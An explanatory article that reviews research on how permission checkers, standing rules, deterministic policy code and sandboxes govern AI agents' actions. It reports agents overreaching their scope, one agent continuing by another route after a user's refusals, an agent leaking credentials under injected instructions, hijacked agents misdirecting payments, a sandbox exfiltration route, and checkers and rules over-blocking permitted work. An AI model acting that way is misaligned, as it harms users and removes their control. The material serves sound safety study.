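Switching to a stronger model did not reduce misses in a test by Yang and colleagues. They sent the recorded requests, without the added rules, to a stronger model from each checker's maker. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35.

Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second, more careful stage of checking. Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict, so each refusal counted as a block. On 224 permitted actions from a separate set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. The miss rate alone would have hidden this problem, because even a checker that was offline would have had no misses.

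More context did not reliably help either. In a separate comparison, nine models, one of them in two versions, judged the same actions through a common procedure. With the original requests, they missed 58% of out-of-scope actions on average. When they were also shown the output of earlier commands and details such as each target's owner, they missed 59%, although false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. The effect on misses varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%.

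The same information became useful once the models had the rules, because the owner's name helps a checker only if it knows that ownership matters. Stating the rules cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, adding command output cut it to 2%, and adding details of the targets cut it to 1%.

### Misses that remain

Some errors persisted because the checker lacked the information to determine what a command would affect. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. The nine models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they had the rules but not that output, and 4% when they had both. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read command output, and such cancellations account for 6 of their 9 remaining misses. Anthropic withholds the output to keep an attacker's planted instructions away from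 the checker, but this also removes information that would help it catch these cancellations.

Codex's checker made a different kind of error by approving actions it had rated as poorly authorized. It rates both how clearly the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In the second run with the rules stated, it approved 22 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It had rated 16 of those 22 as poorly authorized but only moderately risky, and its explanations described 15 of the 16 as reversible, limited or small.

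In these cases, the decider fails even though it has the rule. OpenAI could fix the second kind of failure by blocking any action with a low authorization rating, whatever the risk. That change would do little for the original requests, because the checker rated 74 of the 84 actions as authorized.

A company can test whether a missing rule caused a wrong decision by running the same case again with the rule stated. If the decision changes, the missing rule was the main problem, and the company needs a way to get such rules from users. If it doesn't change, the company should check the model, the facts it receives and the way the product turns its ratings into a verdict. A single miss rate counts both kinds of error together, so a company that reads it as a measure of judgment may pay for a stronger model that still lacks the users' rules.

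### Why the same product blocks 89% of dangerous commands

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study with paid testers, yet Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions recorded by Yang and colleagues. Both figures can be right because the testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so the checker could recognize most of them from the command itself. But a command that deletes a colleague's old test file looks exactly like one that deletes the user's own, so the checker can't tell from the command alone whether the deletion is out of scope.

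AmPermBench offers some evidence that the checker responds more to danger than to permission. On systems where a mistake would do more harm, auto mode blocked 25% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 12% elsewhere, but it also blocked 35% of permitted actions, compared with 9% elsewhere.

A developer's actual miss rate depends on the mix. Let u be the share of bad actions that are bad only because of an unstated rule. If the two measured rates apply, the overall miss rate is

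(1 − u) × 11% + u × 54%.

The checker misses about 15% of bad actions when u is 10% and about 33% when u is 50%. Neither study measured u. It is probably small for a developer working alone on a personal project and larger for a team that shares servers and storage, where much of what an agent can reach belongs to someone else.

### Asking before acting

An agent that doesn't know whose files to delete could ask the user. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents ask, using 2,208 versions of requests for 69 operations tasks. They turned off the permission prompts, so only the agent's own judgment could stop it from acting.

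Agents often guessed. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% ended with the right change and nothing more when the request named the exact target, compared with only 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but they acted about as often when the potential damage was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

How often an agent asked the user depended on both the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs in the open-source program OpenCode. One OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives the model an explicit way to question the user. Several of these models are small or no longer current, so the exact rates may not hold for newer agents.

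Asking a question at the start, such as "only your own files?", could take the user much less effort than a series of permission prompts, because the answer can settle the whole task instead of one command. But Yang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would have to ask.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also write their rules once and reuse them, but in Yan's experiment with 113 non-programmers, those who did this stopped the least overreach. A simulated assistant handled a day of email and travel plans, and 7 of its 18 actions went too far, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

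One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 that went too far, to the participant. The last group first chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time per person |
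|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action (34 people) | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model screens, person decides the rest (44 people) | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes standing rules (35 people) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The time for standing rules includes writing them, and the 13 seconds saved compared with deciding every action could be due to chance. The difference in blocking rates between the two groups, about 20 percentage points after adjustment, is statistically reliable. The difference with the model-screened group is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

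The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the group, the assistant attempted 245 actions that went too far. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participants, who approved 133 (67%). People who decided on every action themselves approved only 40% of the same kinds of overreach.

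Sorting explains only a little of that difference. The "never" rules had already removed some actions that the rule writers would have refused, so the actions left for the prompts were more acceptable. But suppose this group would also have approved 40% of all 245 actions, or about 99, including the 15 that ran automatically. Then 84 of the 199 prompts, or 42%, should have ended in approval. The participants approved 67%.

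Yan's data can't show why the participants who wrote rules were so lenient. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, though they did not report significantly more control than the other groups. Some went against their own earlier answers. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the task that the assistant should never do something, chose "ask" for that category, and was then asked to approve that action. Participants approved it in 24 of those cases.

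The categories were also too broad for firm rules. Choosing "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But breadth can't explain the choices about private information, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, perhaps because they couldn't know in advance what the assistant would need.

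Every participant saw the same script, with no real money or data at stake and the model's screening decisions fixed in advance. The model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participant, so the experiment shows what happens when screening misses nothing. A model that missed some would have let them through without a prompt. Yan assigned all the later recruits to the standing-rules group, so assignment was only partly random. Among the 94 participants from the first round, the standing-rules group and the people who decided every action were 25 points apart, so the later recruits don't explain the gap. However, only 16 of the 94 had written rules.

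More specific rules might work better. Yang and colleagues covered all 128 tasks with eight sentences, because each named an owner, an environment and usually a project. A rule like "delete only my own files in development" settles whether a deletion is allowed, while "ask before deleting" leaves that decision for later. Nobody has shown that ordinary users would write rules this specific, and the researchers could see the correct answers when they wrote theirs.

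### What practitioners know that a checker doesn't

Software practitioners decide on permissions partly by rules they haven't written down. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant one with clearly limited access. Whatever the task, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrator rights.

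A checker could apply those firm limits if someone wrote them down once. Checking whether an action fits the task is harder, because the user's message leaves out part of what they have in mind. One interviewee gave an agent permission to edit every project in a workspace and asked it to change one, assuming that the request made the limit obvious. The agent changed other projects too.

The user at the prompt is therefore the only decider who already knows the unstated rule. This is an advantage over a model, but many users pay too little attention to permission requests to have much chance of using it. Only 47.7% of survey respondents said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The prompt must also show the relevant fact, because a developer who sees only a job number can't tell that the job belongs to a colleague.

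People who don't know the user's restriction make the same kind of mistake as a checker. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers judged requests on behalf of an imaginary user. They approved 55.0% of bad requests when they saw only a short description, and 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the action. Approvals fell further when the prompt also included the user's restriction and the agent's earlier steps, but the experiment can't separate the effects of those two additions.

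Even a user who knows the rule may refuse a command without telling the agent the rule. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee had never stated the limit behind the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new method respected it.

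## Agents behind fixed rules: the model proposes and code decides

A checker can enforce only the limits that a developer has written down, but ordinary code can often do this without a model. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the work into three steps. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, a program that contains no language model checks the action against the written policy, and another component carries it out only if the program approves.

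The model requests an action and code makes the final decision, so the model is neither an advisor nor a filter. For a payment, the code receives the recipient and amount but not the conversation behind the request, so manipulating the model into requesting a payment doesn't change whether the code approves it.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated scams against 11 leading models acting as personal assistants. Every model complied some of the time. In the Chinese-language tests, the scams' success rates ranged from 16.9% to 84.3%, depending on the model.

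### One payment through the check

*Provable Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles invoices for Acme. Jane has authorized it to pay approved vendors, with limits of $5,000 and $25,000. Suppose the $5,000 limit applies to each payment and the $25,000 limit to each day's total. The agent proposes to pay $3,800 to an established vendor, then $50,000 to a new one.

| Part of the request | What the code checks | $3,800 invoice | $50,000 proposal |
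|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Is the agent's authorization from Jane still valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Action | Does it cover payments? | Yes | Yes |
| Resource | May the agent pay from this account? | Yes | Yes |
| Context | Is the vendor approved? | Yes | No |
| Context | Is the amount within both limits? | Yes | No |
| Decision | | Allow | Refuse, or ask a person |
| Log | | Request, decision and reason | Request, decision and reason |

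The Open Agent Passport, which Uchibeke (2026) introduced in *Before the Tool Call*, works in much the same way. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. The code refuses a request if the passport has expired, if no policy covers the action or if the request breaks a rule. It can also pass a request to a person, although the March version had not yet implemented that option. It signs every log entry, which makes tampering detectable. The median decision took 53 milliseconds.

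### A contest with a level nobody could win

Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest. Participants tried to persuade a simulated bank's AI agent to transfer money, with a $5,000 prize for beating the hardest of five levels. The code made 4,437 decisions over 1,151 sessions. On Level 1, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts on Level 5 did.

Both levels used the same model and checking code but very different policies. The Level 1 passport allowed payments to anyone, up to a high limit. The Level 5 passport permitted no actions or recipients and had a limit of $0. In *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, Uchibeke calls Level 5 "unwinnable by design."

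An agent with the Level 5 passport couldn't pay a salary, refund a customer or settle an electricity bill. The passport has a miss rate of zero and a false-block rate of 100%, the same as if the bank hadn't connected the agent to its payment system.

The 74.6% also needs careful interpretation. Participants manipulated the model, but no rule prohibited the transfers they obtained. The same code ran on Level 1, where it allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it (99%), but it allowed none under the other policy. Participants also chose which levels to attempt, so the comparison wasn't randomized.

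A follow-up study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), makes a fairer comparison by replaying 4,371 of the contest's attacks against 14 models, with and without the check. On Levels 2 to 4, the policy allows payments only to one or three named recipients, up to a cap.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | Model behind the check |
|---|---|---|
| Replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Replays with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
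| Replays with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check stopped forbidden payments without stopping the others. But the models alone paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of replays, so the failure it removed was much rarer than a reader might infer from the 74.6% figure. The share of replays may understate the risk, because an attacker can try many times. The 140 forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 original sessions, or 3%.

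All the requests in the study came from people attacking the agent, so the study can't show how often the rules would block honest customers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but has released the data and the scoring code.

### What the rules guarantee

Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that if the checking program applies only fixed rules and checks every action before it runs, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the program denies. A classifier with a miss rate above zero cannot provide this guarantee.

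The theorem covers only denied actions, so it protects Acme only to the extent that the rules deny the right ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a similar system, warns that a wrong rule or a missing exception can still produce an incorrect decision. If Acme mistakenly enters a limit of $50,000 instead of $5,000, the code will enforce the $50,000 limit.

The facts that reach the code must also be true. Suppose an online checkout is for $200, but the agent reports a price of $1. A rule against payments above $100 would allow the payment. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that avoids this by reading the amount from the signed checkout and rejecting any request in which separately supplied facts conflict with the checkout.

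Every action has to pass through the check. If the agent can also reach the bank through a web browser, rules on its payment tool don't limit what it does through the browser.

### Permitted payments to the wrong people

Even when all these conditions hold, a permitted action can do harm. An agent that is allowed to send email can send a cruel or misleading message. In the replayed contest, 25,370 runs ended in a payment that an attacker had asked for and the rules allowed. The money went to approved recipients, but Uchibeke did not try to determine whether any payment was justified.

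*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where every payment is valid but all the money is misdirected. A company plans four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. It approves the original recipient and one alternative for each payment, and allows at most one payment to be switched to its alternative. It later decides to switch the largest payment, but the payments are due before the code can verify that decision.

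The company caps the total paid to alternative recipients at 12 units, which is enough to allow any single switch. A hijacked agent can pay 12 to the original recipient of the largest payment, who is now the wrong recipient, and 4 to each of the other three alternatives. The alternatives receive exactly 12 in total, so the cap holds. Each payment has an approved recipient, the right amount and a valid signature, but all 24 units go to the wrong people.

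A better rule counts switches instead of adding up amounts. With only one switch allowed, the agent can misdirect the 12 and one of the 4s, or 16 units. No rule can do better without blocking a legitimate plan, because switching a 4-unit payment is also a plan the company approved, and the code can't tell which plan is current. In general, if the company allows q switches and each alternative receives the same amount as the original recipient, the smallest achievable worst-case loss is

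the sum of the 2q largest payments.

With q = 1, the loss is 12 + 4 = 16. It falls to zero if the payments can wait until the code verifies the company's decision.

### When a model supplies one of the facts

Code can compare an amount with a limit, but it can't easily tell whether an account number came from the user or from a stranger's email that the agent read. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a model only to read the text and choose from a short list of labels that record, for example, whether a value came from an untrusted source. Code then applies the rules to the labels.

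When a rule depends on a label the model assigns, a wrong label can lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a rule blocks payments to account numbers from untrusted sources, and the model wrongly labels 3% of such numbers as coming from the user. The code applies the rule correctly but still allows 3% of the payments it should block. The theorem doesn't help, because the code never denied those payments.

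However, the damage is smaller than if the model decided alone, because a wrong label can't raise Acme's $5,000 limit or add a vendor to its list. The weakest design lets an action depend on a single label, with no other rule to limit it.

In tests with one recent model, ActGov cut the success rate of attacks hidden in emails and other content from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (60.0%, down from 76.7%). With another model, the attack success rate fell from 4.6% to 0.4% and task completion didn't change. The results don't show whether the attacks that still succeeded exploited wrong labels or gaps in the rules.

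*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) uses a learned model to score whether a document is trustworthy enough to count as evidence. For example, a rule might require an approved change ticket before an agent updates a live system. If the model rejects a genuine ticket, a person reviews the request, which causes a delay. If it accepts a forged one, the requirement counts as met. When the researchers removed the evidence requirement in a simulation, the system wrongly allowed 29% of all cases, up from none.

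### Whether the decision takes effect

Rejecting an action protects nobody if the software runs it anyway. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested in November whether three models handling customer orders would obey rejections that no separate code enforced. Each model was given 100 cases, with the action approved in one run and rejected in another. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. With 300 cases, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 1%.

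The surrounding software did worse in tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. The tested workflows paused for approval while other steps ran in parallel. After the pause, the software blocked all 672 rejected actions but also failed to resume 336 of 672 approved ones, even though it had recorded the approvals. Repairing the scheduling code fixed the omissions.

Four of 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n failed more dangerously, by carrying out the action after the person clicked "Reject." Three never checked which button the person had clicked, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post regardless. The fourth recorded the rejection as an approval.

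An approval can also become invalid before the software acts on it. In another test, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that enough money stayed in the account. A different payment then reduced the balance, but the software made the transfer anyway in every such run. It should have checked the balance again immediately before the transfer.

Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to expose problems, so these rates don't measure how often the problems happen in practice. But the faults would have the same effect if code had made the decision instead of a person. A company can test for them by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether it happens anyway, which is more reliable than reading the log.

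### Sandboxes limit the damage

A sandbox, such as the one Codex works in, restricts a program no matter who approved its actions. The expected harm from mistaken approvals is roughly

chance of a mistaken approval × damage the action can do.

Better rules and reviewers reduce the chance of a mistake, while a sandbox reduces the damage.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A checker that compares actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented the leak.

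Sandboxes also save users work. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files in its working folder but blocks network access by default. Most actions inside the sandbox need no approval, so using it cut permission prompts by 84%.

But a sandbox can't replace rules about what an action means. Uchibeke gives the example of an agent with a limit of $100 per payment that tries to charge $500. If the sandbox permits connections to the payment service, the charge goes through. A sandbox is still useful when a rule permits a command without anyone knowing what the script behind it does, because the sandbox limits which files the script can damage.

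A permitted connection can be too broad. Anthropic's Cowork product, an agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed that destination. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this connection to send a user's files to the attacker's own account there. The sandbox checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. It now accepts only requests that carry the credentials of the user's session.

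Isolation creates a problem for security teams too. The monitoring software on a company's computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's sandbox. Administrators can export activity logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### The case against rules alone

Somebody has to keep the rules up to date. The Open Agent Passport's policies change only when a person edits them, so someone has to edit them for every new vendor. Old permissions also pile up, so AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* advises companies to review their agents' permissions every quarter and remove unused ones.

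Rules also handle unforeseen cases badly. Zhang and colleagues built one set of rules from the tasks in one benchmark and tried it on another. No attacks succeeded, but mostly because the rules stopped the agent from working. It completed only 10% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules built for the second benchmark.

Rules are often unnecessarily cautious even when they suit the task. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had two people judge 150 invented requests based on EU and Austrian law, and they agreed that 80 should go ahead. Three rule engines sent 30 of those 80 to a person for review. A language model sent one, and it agreed with the human judges on 97.3% of the 150 requests, compared with 80% for the rules. Neither the rules nor the model wrongly allowed any of the other 70 requests, but 70 is too few to rule out a miss rate of about 4%, and nobody was trying to deceive the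 model.

Bhattarai and Vu accept that good rules are hard to write and that cautious ones will sometimes block legitimate work. They consider the guarantee worth these drawbacks, but they also set a target of less than 5% false blocks. A company can check its own rate before enforcing new rules by first running them in a mode that logs what they would refuse without refusing it, as AWS recommends. Such a trial covers only the requests that arrive while it runs, so a new kind of task can still cause many refusals later.

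Those refusals put pressure on whoever maintains the rules to loosen them. If Acme's agent keeps stopping because a vendor is not yet on the list, the quickest fix is to allow payments to any vendor. Many developers have already given their coding agents similarly broad permissions to avoid approval prompts. The code would still enforce Acme's other rules, but a hijacked agent could send a stranger five payments of $5,000 a day, $25,000 in total, without breaking any of them.
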